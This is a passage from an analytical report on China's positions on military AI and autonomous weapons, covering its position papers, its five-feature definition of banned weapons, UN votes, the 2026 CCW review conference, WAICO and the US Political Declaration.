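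The position paper also says that "human beings rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in the outcome of a war. This is closer to Mao Zedong's 1938 argument that people, not weapons, decide wars than to a promise about who makes decisions, which is how Takshashila's commentary reads it. Mao's argument was about how to win and did not call for limits on any weapon.

In the white paper, China also says that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" but "advances its military intelligence", an awkward translation of intelligentization. It will do so in line with "global military revolution trends", among other things. There is no agreed definition of an AI arms race, so the promise would be very hard to break. Keeping pace with other armies is also much of what people mean by racing. China rules out a nuclear arms race in the same document, yet its nuclear arsenal has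 been growing fast, so Chinese officials evidently don't think such a pledge prevents a build-up. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) found no commitment in the white paper to restrict any specific weapons system.

In February 2026 Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, presented China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the A Coruña summit. The slogan and Li's five principles had already appeared in *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the Chinese original of China's April 2025 submission, but his tone was sharper. According to the ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he told states to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", which implies that some state already has that advantage. He also said that China would advance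 intelligentization, stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency".

| Subject | December 2021 | April 2025 | November 2025 (AI passage) | February 2026 (readout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute advantage | States should not seek it | States should not seek it through AI | Absent; elsewhere, an accusation against "a certain country" | States should abandon their "obsession" with it |
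| Human control of weapons | Required | Required | Required, "to prevent unauthorized actions" | Required "always" |
| Suspension at any time | States should make efforts | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China's own military AI | Absent | Absent | China will advance it without racing | China will advance it without racing |
| Technology barriers | Opposed | Rules should not hinder peaceful uses | Opposed | Rules should allow for peaceful uses |
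| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The blank nuclear row is odd because in November 2024, before three of these four texts appeared, Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Policy transparency" is also a modest offer. Rust points out that on nuclear weapons, China regards openness about intentions and policies as the most important kind of transparency and resists disclosing its capabilities. If China treats AI the same way, other governments will get more statements but no way to check them.

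Chinese officials have sometimes asked for more in speeches than in formal papers. When Li Song presented the 2021 paper, he said that great powers should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems" (South China Morning Post, *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*). China's delegation made the same request of all states at the UN in October 2025 (*中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*). The white paper published the following month contained only a call for a "prudent and responsible approach". In June 2026, China's ambassador described military AI as an "irreversible trend" but still insisted on human control at all times (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*).

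Human control is China's most consistent demand, and China has kept making it as AI has become far more useful to armies. This somewhat supports the restraint reading. The support would be stronger if China had also kept its only concrete engineering requirement, the power to suspend a weapon.

The Defence Ministry widened the demand in March 2026, when its spokesman Jiang Bin warned against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). His warning followed reports that American forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. If applied to China, that standard would cover software that advises PLA commanders, which the 2021 clause on "relevant weapon systems" does not clearly cover.

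## Which autonomous weapons does China say it would ban?

In April 2018, at a meeting of the CCW's expert group in Geneva, Chinese diplomats said that China wanted to negotiate a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to back such a ban, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots added it to a list of countries calling for one. The group noted that the Chinese delegation had made clear it wanted to ban the use of these weapons, not their development. China's 2021 position paper did not propose a ban on any weapon.

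Under a use-only ban, an army may design, test and stockpile the weapon, so it could start using it as soon as the order came. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of poison gas in war, and several of its members built up large stocks in case an enemy broke it. A use-only ban would suit a government that wants these weapons kept off the battlefield but doesn't trust its rivals, and would equally suit one that hasn't made up its mind. China also has a practical argument, since software that teaches a drone to recognise vehicles has plenty of civilian uses, and a ban on developing it would be hard to police.

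### The five features

What such a ban would cover depends on what counts as fully autonomous. China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon in a working paper for the same 2018 meeting. It repeated them almost word for word in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the source of the definitions below.

| Feature | China's definition | What would take a weapon outside it |
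|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or some other sufficient means, to kill | Carrying only cameras or jammers |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Human control over part of the task |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A working recall command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Software that attacks some things and spares others |
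| Evolution | It learns by itself from its surroundings and gains abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | Software that stays fixed after launch |

The two papers list nearly the same features but use them for different purposes. In 2018 China used them to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked them was not covered. In 2022 it used them to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and added a class of "acceptable" ones for states to regulate. China was therefore willing to discuss rules for many more weapons than before.

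### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China suggested that states could prohibit the unacceptable weapons through a legal instrument, following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. An acceptable weapon could have "a high degree of autonomy", as long as it was always under human control and people could suspend it at any time. It would also have to comply with the main rules of the laws of war, which require armies to tell soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The ban would be international, but countries would choose their own measures for regulating acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation".

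China was open about wanting to keep most military autonomy. It divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that a weapon with autonomy at some of these stages is not necessarily indiscriminate. It also wrote that autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt on the battlefield, and that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

The blinding-laser protocol, which states adopted in 1995, bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. A protocol modeled on it would leave China as free to develop autonomous weapons as its 2018 proposal would have, although the 2022 paper refers to prohibiting the weapons and not just their use.

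The same precedent counts slightly in China's favour. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, was at arms fairs offering a portable laser that could damage eyesight. China still joined the protocol in 1998, so it has accepted a CCW ban that affected one of its own products, though the laser was never important to the PLA.

### Must a weapon have all five features?

China's 2022 paper is ambiguous on this point. It introduces the features with the phrase "should include but not limited to", which normally widens a category. But if a weapon must have every listed feature to be banned, each feature that diplomats add will narrow the ban.

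In the paper's next paragraph, China proposes a legal prohibition on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", and it never proposes one for weapons with fewer. A single characteristic can't be enough, because lethality is one of the five and every rifle is lethal. China also didn't propose anything in between, such as a ban on any lethal weapon that nobody controls and nobody can stop. It did encourage "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", so negotiators could still change what those two characteristics mean.

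### A loitering munition, feature by feature

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a crew launches one over a front line to destroy air-defence vehicles. The drone's software compares its camera footage with stored images, picks a vehicle and dives at it without human approval. An operator follows the drone on a screen and can recall it by radio until the last few seconds before impact.

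The drone is plainly lethal, but it is debatable whether it is autonomous under China's definition, which requires human control to be absent for the whole task. After launch the drone observes, orients, decides and acts by itself. However, people chose the area and the type of target, and one of them still supervises it. Whether the drone meets the definition depends on whether supervision counts as control.

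The drone lacks the other three features. Its operator can recall it, so it can be terminated. It looks for one kind of vehicle, so it doesn't kill regardless of target. Its software may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, but it is still designed to distinguish between targets. And it doesn't evolve, because its stored images stay the same until engineers update them. The drone therefore has one feature for certain and another arguably, so the ban doesn't cover it. It even appears to qualify as acceptable while its radio link works.

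Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals and that China bought in the 1990s, works without a link to an operator. Nobody can stop it after launch, and it is hard to argue that anybody controls it. But the ban would not cover it either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

| Feature | Munition with recall | Munition without recall | Buried anti-personnel mine |
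|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes, short of digging it up |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |
| Banned, if all five are required | No | No | No |

The mine comes closest to meeting the criteria for the ban, though it contains no computer. China would call it an automatic weapon, not an autonomous one, and other treaties deal with mines. But the comparison shows how much the ban excludes by requiring that a weapon evolve. A machine that killed everyone it encountered, and that nobody could stop, would still fall outside the ban if it did not learn.

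The munition without recall falls into a gap between China's categories of acceptable and unacceptable weapons. It can't be acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, and it isn't unacceptable, because it lacks two of the five features. China didn't explain what should happen to weapons like this. Its proposal would be among the strictest that any major military power has made if states had to give up every weapon that failed the conditions for acceptable ones, but it would require almost nothing if they had to give up only weapons with all five features. A government that was hedging would find this gap useful, though it could also come from careless drafting by diplomats who didn't check that their two lists covered every weapon.

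### Is the banned class empty?

Probably no commander would want a weapon with all five features. It would attack anything it met, including the commander's own troops. Nobody could call it off, and it would develop abilities its makers hadn't foreseen. China would lose little by giving up such a weapon, so its offer to do so is weak evidence of its intentions.

Another objection is that China's ban would prohibit only uses that are already unlawful. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, and the ban covers only weapons that have all five features, one of which is killing indiscriminately.

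China's defenders can partly answer this by noting that specific treaties often reinforce general law, because they give governments something definite to cite and a regular meeting at which to complain. The laser protocol was narrow too, and didn't cover the lasers armies use to measure distances or dazzle people temporarily, yet no army has openly fielded a weapon designed to blind. A narrow protocol on autonomous weapons could also give states a forum to agree on wider limits later.

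Narrow definitions are also a normal way to open a negotiation, and the basic structure of China's proposal has become popular. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that under this "two-tier approach," as diplomats call it, states would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The CCW's experts discussed the idea in 2022 but did not find enough common ground. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that its draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that agreed. The draft left open which weapons states should ban and which they should only restrict.

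States can agree on two tiers and still disagree about which tier nearly every real weapon belongs in. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants the prohibition to include autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice", and any whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. That might well cover the munition without recall, even if it couldn't learn and didn't kill indiscriminately, because air-defence vehicles have crews inside them.

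There is little sign that China has moved from its definition, as we would expect by now if it was an opening position. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW in November, doesn't mention the five features or propose a wider list. China's support for a treaty has also become more conditional. Its diplomats wanted to negotiate a protocol in 2018, but in an October 2025 statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature".

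China hasn't said which conditions it has in mind, but its 2022 paper suggests that one is a definition of these weapons, which it called "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". Governments agreed on a working definition in September 2026, so that obstacle is now much smaller. If China starts pressing for negotiations, it will have been telling the truth about what it was waiting for, but if it sets a new condition, the phrase was probably a way to postpone a decision.

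### The General Assembly votes

China can't rely on a single objector to block a resolution in the General Assembly. China abstained on the resolution of November 2023, and the First Committee adopted another on October 29, 2026, by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, identifies the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China and India must therefore have voted yes, abstained or been absent.

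| First Committee vote | China | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Abstained | Yes | No | No |
| October 2026 | Did not vote no | No | No | Did not vote no |

The positioning reading does not easily explain China's abstention in 2023. The resolution created no legal duties and most developing countries supported it, so a government that wanted only credit would have voted yes. China prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, and it may have abstained because the resolution gave the General Assembly a bigger role by asking the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. That would not explain an abstention in 2026, because the newer resolution called on the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations".

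The American voting record changed more than China's. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but, after a change of president, opposed the 2026 one. It gave up as little by voting yes in 2023 as China would have.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and many governments saw the one in November 2026 as the moment to begin negotiating a treaty. The expert group had adopted its elements for an instrument by consensus on September 4, its chair, the Dutch ambassador, later reported, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan, which named no weapons to ban. China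 could have sponsored it without giving up its own definition, but it was not one of the seven.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee handling the issue, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

The week before the conference opened, Russia stalled two smaller CCW meetings by demanding limits on when observers could speak. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, its target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. On Monday, November 16, Russia also held up the conference's agenda.

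By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist notes that the figure included states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

States then weakened the text in stages, which Løvold followed from Geneva. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. The majority kept making concessions through the night, and the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft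 called on states only to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States wanted voluntary norms. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), the Singaporean broadcaster CNA also blamed Israel for weakening the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, said that the next stage would establish which weapons the laws of war should prohibit and which weapons states could regulate, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. If he is right, the two-tier approach has survived even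 though the text no longer uses the terms for it.

None of these accounts lists China among the countries that weakened the text. China had little reason to object to the result. A year earlier, it had asked for discussions to continue in the CCW by consensus, and for a binding instrument only when conditions were mature. The conference produced two more years of consensus-based talks in the CCW on an instrument that may or may not be binding. China's 2025 paper also called for balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns", similar to an argument Russia made in the expert group in 2024 and cited again at the conference. Many governments talk about that balance, so the similarity doesn't show that China and Russia were working together.

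### What support is worth when others will block

China could have plainly told the conference that it would accept a binding protocol and gotten credit for it, confident that it would never have to comply. Everyone already knew that Russia and the United States opposed a protocol, and under the consensus rule their opposition was enough to block it.

China's support for the protocol is much weaker evidence of restraint when other states are certain to block it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Start with a 50% chance that China wants restraint and a 50% chance that it is positioning itself. When others are certain to block, China might support the protocol 90% of the time if it wants restraint and 75% of the time if it is positioning itself. Its support would then raise the probability of restraint only to 55%. Now suppose that Russia and the United States had dropped their objections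 and China's consent would have brought the protocol into being. China might then agree 70% of the time if it wants restraint and 20% of the time if it is positioning itself, and its agreement would raise the probability of restraint to 78%.

Supporting a protocol would have had some drawbacks for China even if the protocol had no chance of succeeding. China would have been siding against Russia on a subject that Russia cared about enough to hold up an entire conference. Other governments could also quote the promise back at China later, when the objectors had changed their minds. But the hardest bargaining took place behind closed doors, where a delegation can help the majority without embarrassing Moscow in public. China's definition also protects it, because China could accept a protocol in principle and then insist on all five features when the drafting began.

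China's views on scope are therefore more informative than its views on whether to have a treaty. If China offered to ban every lethal weapon that people can't stop after launch, it would drop learning and indiscriminate killing from its definition. The ban would then cover weapons that armies already own, such as the Harpy. Without waiting for Russia or anyone else, China could also promise not to use such weapons, just as it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

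A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would be another test of China's support for a ban, because no single government could block it. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare one, modelled on the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China has joined neither of those treaties, nor have the United States, Russia or India. China calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons, and it has a reasonable case, since a treaty without the major military powers would leave out most of the weapons. But because a single government can block a treaty in the CCW, China can also support a ban there for years without having to obey one.

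## What does the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative say about military AI, and to whom?

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The forum is named after China's programme of financing and building railways, ports and power stations abroad. The audience was much friendlier than the one Chinese diplomats face in Geneva. Most of the governments present were from developing countries, and the most prominent guest was Vladimir Putin.

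China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) two days later. Its eleven proposals are mostly about civilian AI and cover privacy, discrimination, ethics reviews, risk testing and help for poorer countries. China's ambassador to the UN then sent the text to the secretary-general. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the initiative under agenda items on both development and security, including information security and the ban on biological weapons.

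### One sentence about armies

One 25-word sentence in the roughly 920-word English text concerns military use. It says that "all countries, especially major countries, should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" toward researching, developing and applying AI in the military field.

China also objects to using AI to spread disinformation, interfere in other countries' internal affairs or endanger their sovereignty. Armed forces run influence campaigns too, so one could generously count this objection as military, which would bring the military share to about 6%.

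The Initiative's sentence on military AI closely follows the start of the 2021 position paper's paragraph on strategic security, but leaves out the request not to seek absolute military advantage. The remaining commitment would be almost impossible to break, because no government describes its own attitude as reckless. However, it covers more uses of AI than the 2021 clause on human control, which applied only to "relevant weapon systems". Bruun and colleagues note that since 2023, diplomats have increasingly discussed AI for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis as well as autonomous weapons, and China's sentence covers all of these.

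The Initiative also calls on "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but this request doesn't mention weapons. The Chinese readout of Xi's meeting with Trump in November 2026 used nearly the same words. Xi may therefore have been repeating China's general AI policy when Bessent understood him to be agreeing to something about military decisions.

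Chinese diplomats later reused parts of the Initiative in their papers on military AI. China's April 2025 submission on the military domain repeated the Initiative's call for risk-based testing and "agile governance", which had been about AI in general. This is some evidence that the diplomats wanted China's civilian and military policies to match, though the ideas they reused were general.

### Equal rights, open trade and the UN

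China wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". This offers developing countries access to technology without conditions on how they govern themselves. The words "social system" also protect China, since they imply that one-party rule is no reason to deny a country advanced chips. The clause has no exception for weapons, so it could give every government an equal right to military AI. That is hard to reconcile with the request in the 2021 paper that states curb the spread of military AI.

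The same paragraph opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the restrictions on October 17, 2023, the day before Xi spoke. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Chinese officials must have drafted the Initiative earlier, and the 2021 paper had already ended with similar complaints. Japan and the Netherlands had joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking machines, so the three countries fit China's description of an exclusive group.

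"Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN's usual term for sanctions that the Security Council hasn't authorised. The General Assembly condemns them almost every year, mainly with developing countries' votes. By using the term, China linked its complaint about chips to a cause that Cuba and Iran had championed for decades. But China restricts exports too. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, though it later suspended the ban.

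China supported talks at the UN about creating an international body for AI, and asked for developing countries to have a greater voice. Most UN members are developing countries, so the proposal would give them influence they lacked in the G7, a group of rich democracies that was then writing its own AI principles. It would also suit China, because the United States and its allies are a minority in the General Assembly. But China also worked with Western governments. Two weeks after Xi's speech, it signed the closing declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as did the United States.

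### From a speech to an organisation

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. It called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase China could cite against export controls, though the American government evidently didn't think it required lifting any. The resolution covers only non-military AI, as does an American resolution that the Assembly had adopted in March with China among its co-sponsors.

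In September 2024 China promised to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In July 2025 it published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has thirteen points on subjects such as infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and safety. The plan doesn't mention military AI, on which China had sent the UN a separate submission in April.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental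 AI cooperation organization* (2026). China had supported discussions at the UN about a new institution, but then founded WAICO outside the UN, with its headquarters in Shanghai.

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains the agreement article by article. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include training, joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and aligning national rules and technical standards. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. China, which prefers consensus in the CCW, has therefore accepted some risk of losing a vote, but in an organisation that it founded and that doesn't deal with weapons.

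China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, Yicai quoted Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that China was the first country to ratify and that this showed its sincerity and firm commitment. By then WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so two other countries also had to ratify it before WAICO could legally exist.

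| Text | Date | Purpose | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Proposes principles for developing and governing AI | One sentence |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Encourages help for developing countries | Outside its scope |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Sets out thirteen areas for cooperation | No mention |
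| WAICO agreement | Signed July 2026 | Creates an organisation for AI cooperation | Outside its scope |

### Why leave out the armies?

Governments often exclude armed forces from general rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, for example, and the UN discusses civilian and military AI in separate processes, which Bruun and colleagues review. Defence ministries guard their secrets, and the diplomats who know about weapons usually work in other forums. China's decision to leave military AI out of WAICO is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, particularly since China kept making statements about it elsewhere.

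WAICO's membership suggests another reason. Russia and Belarus signed the agreement in July 2026, and in October both voted against the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Other signatories included Brazil, which had led a group of countries pressing for negotiations on those weapons, and Pakistan, which has called for a ban since 2013. If China had proposed rules on military AI, the founding members would have disagreed at once and Russia might have stayed away. Any rules WAICO adopted also wouldn't have bound the United States, Israel or India.

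Even so, the exclusion in Article 3 limits only what WAICO itself may work on, not what members do with the technology afterwards. WAICO may help its members obtain AI models and train engineers, and armies can use both. Its members include Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Myanmar and Sudan, where civil wars began in 2021 and 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency also promotes a civilian technology, but it inspects nuclear material to check that states haven't diverted it to weapons. None of the functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO involves inspection. Copies of an AI model would be much harder for inspectors to track than uranium, but China could at least have proposed that recipients pledge not to use shared systems for military purposes without legal review.

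### The case that China wants influence

On the positioning reading, China used the Initiative to get its ideas onto the agenda before other governments had settled the rules. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as the product of years of Chinese work on an alternative to existing arrangements. If members adopt Chinese technical standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. Magliveras adds that WAICO could take part in the UN's AI dialogue as an organisation in its own right, which would give China another way to influence the talks.

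On the positioning reading, the Initiative is also an appeal for allies. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that WAICO answered "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries. Magliveras thinks its promoters are more concerned with Asia and Africa, and perhaps Latin America, than with Western states. These regions have many votes in the General Assembly, so their goodwill could help China in debates on weapons as well as trade.

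Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reported that WAICO was gaining members while the United States was telling countries to choose. China could easily draw a contrast by pointing out that any state may apply to join WAICO. CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, warned in *What is WAICO* (2026) that the new organisation could deepen the divide between Chinese and Western approaches to governing AI.

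### Can a government want both influence and rules?

China's defenders can reply that a government may want both influence and rules. Governments that draft rules normally want the rules to suit them, and the United States also sought support for its own AI resolution in 2024. Wanting credit for a rule doesn't mean a government intends to break it. China also went beyond giving a speech: in just over three years, it passed a resolution, offered training, hosted the negotiations that led to a new organisation and ratified the agreement.

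The list of members would suit either a government seeking allies against Washington or one that sincerely wanted to help countries with little AI of their own. SESEC names 37 countries, placing 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. None belongs to the EU or NATO. The members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, which have all faced heavy American sanctions, but also Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, which have close economic ties with the West.

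Not every country that China courted joined. The Shanghai conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but only 29 countries signed. An opinion article in The Week, *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that security concerns and other partnerships may have kept India out. Even the governments that signed may simply want another supplier. Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026) finds that countries in the Global South have a growing choice of AI partners, including India and the Gulf states. Their membership is therefore poor evidence that they accept China's views on AI, let alone on weapons.

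There is less evidence about money. According to Magliveras, the WAICO agreement allows contributions from member states, other governments, companies and individuals, as well as income from joint projects. The Council, where members make the decisions, will set national contributions using a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. The agreement gives no amounts, so we can't tell from China's ratification how much it will pay. Workshops and a headquarters cost money, but they also bring China prestige and potential customers, so the spending barely helps us decide between the two accounts.

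China's defenders are right that its motives can be mixed, and its persistence is good evidence that it wants a lasting role in governing civilian AI. But the projects it has spent this money and effort on exclude military AI or don't mention it, so they can't show that China is willing to limit its army, just as American spending on civilian AI safety wouldn't show that the Pentagon was willing to limit the US military.

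China could extend the work to military AI without changing WAICO's agreement, for example by inviting officials from member states to workshops on checking that weapons using AI comply with the laws of war. If Chinese instructors used PLA systems as examples, other governments would learn how China tests its weapons and could ask why it had approved them. A government that wanted only to look responsible would have reason to avoid those questions, so such workshops would be better evidence of restraint than more training in civilian AI.

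## Why has China stayed out of the US declaration and later summit texts?

While China was setting up its own organisation for civilian AI, other governments were inviting it to endorse their texts on military AI. China endorsed the one from the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. It has not joined the Political Declaration, which the United States launched at the same summit, and it turned down the closing texts of the next two summits, in Seoul and A Coruña. Chinese officials have said little about their reasons, so the best clues come from comparing what China accepted with what it refused.

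### The Political Declaration

The US State Department published the first version of the Declaration on February 16, 2023. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law, it took rules that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted and extended them to other countries. The rules are based on the assumption that armies will use AI, and are meant to make them use it carefully. Bonnie Jenkins, then a senior State Department official for arms control, called this approach "responsible speed". An official at Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

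By the end of October 2023, the United States had announced no endorsements of its declaration. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had joined. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the revised text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

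The revised Declaration's ten measures apply to payroll software as well as weapons. States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee the applications with the gravest consequences. Armies should give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, train the people who use it and reduce unintended bias. They should also be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. A state's own defence personnel must be able to audit how engineers developed a system, but the state doesn't have to let foreigners do so.

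States that join also promise, without being legally bound, to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures and to keep discussing them with the other members.

Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that 45 countries had joined the US declaration by November 13, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. The total had reached 54 when the State Department hosted the first full meeting in March 2024. In *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), Akin Gump counted participants from 60 countries, so at least six of those countries had not joined. The members planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal would chair with the United States.

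The Declaration's status under Donald Trump is unclear. His administration has rejected similar texts, including the one from A Coruña, which recommends legal reviews, training, rigorous testing and defined uses for each system. Two years earlier, American diplomats were urging other governments to accept much the same recommendations.

### The nuclear clause that disappeared

One of the twelve measures in the February 2023 version called on states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022. The November version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

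It is unclear why the State Department removed the clause. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* reported that the United States had also asked other nations to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which suggests that American officials had decided to pursue the subject separately. A separate effort would have made sense because nearly all the states joining the Declaration had no nuclear weapons.

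China did not join in November, after the nuclear clause had been removed, so the clause was probably not the main obstacle.

### How far apart are the American and Chinese texts?

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, told the same publication that the measures were "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". China had already agreed to something similar on many points in its 2021 position paper.

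| Subject | Political Declaration, November 2023 | China's position paper, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Take steps such as legal reviews | Obey the laws of war |
| Responsibility | Keep AI within a human chain of command | Hold humans responsible |
| Training | Teach users what a system can and can't do | Train operators |
| Stopping a system | Have safeguards, such as deactivation | Make efforts to ensure suspension at any time |
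| Human control | No general requirement | Relevant weapons must be under human control |
| Testing | Test rigorously throughout a system's life | No testing scheme |
| Reporting | Release "appropriate information" | No requirement |
| Military advantage | No limit | Don't seek absolute advantage |
| Technology barriers | Not mentioned | Remove them |
| Future rules | Discussions among members | A universal regime |

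China's position and the Declaration are close in the first four rows. On human control, China's demand is stricter, at least on paper, since the Declaration calls only for users who can make "appropriate context-informed judgments". The Declaration is more practical about testing and reporting. American officials left out China's demands about military advantage and technology barriers.

An army that already followed China's 2021 paper would therefore have little trouble complying with the Declaration. It would have to do more testing and keep better records, and its government would have to publish something about the results. China may dislike some of these changes, but the two governments largely agree on how a responsible army should behave. They disagree more about who should write the rules and whether the rules should also cover chips and the balance of power.

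### Three summits

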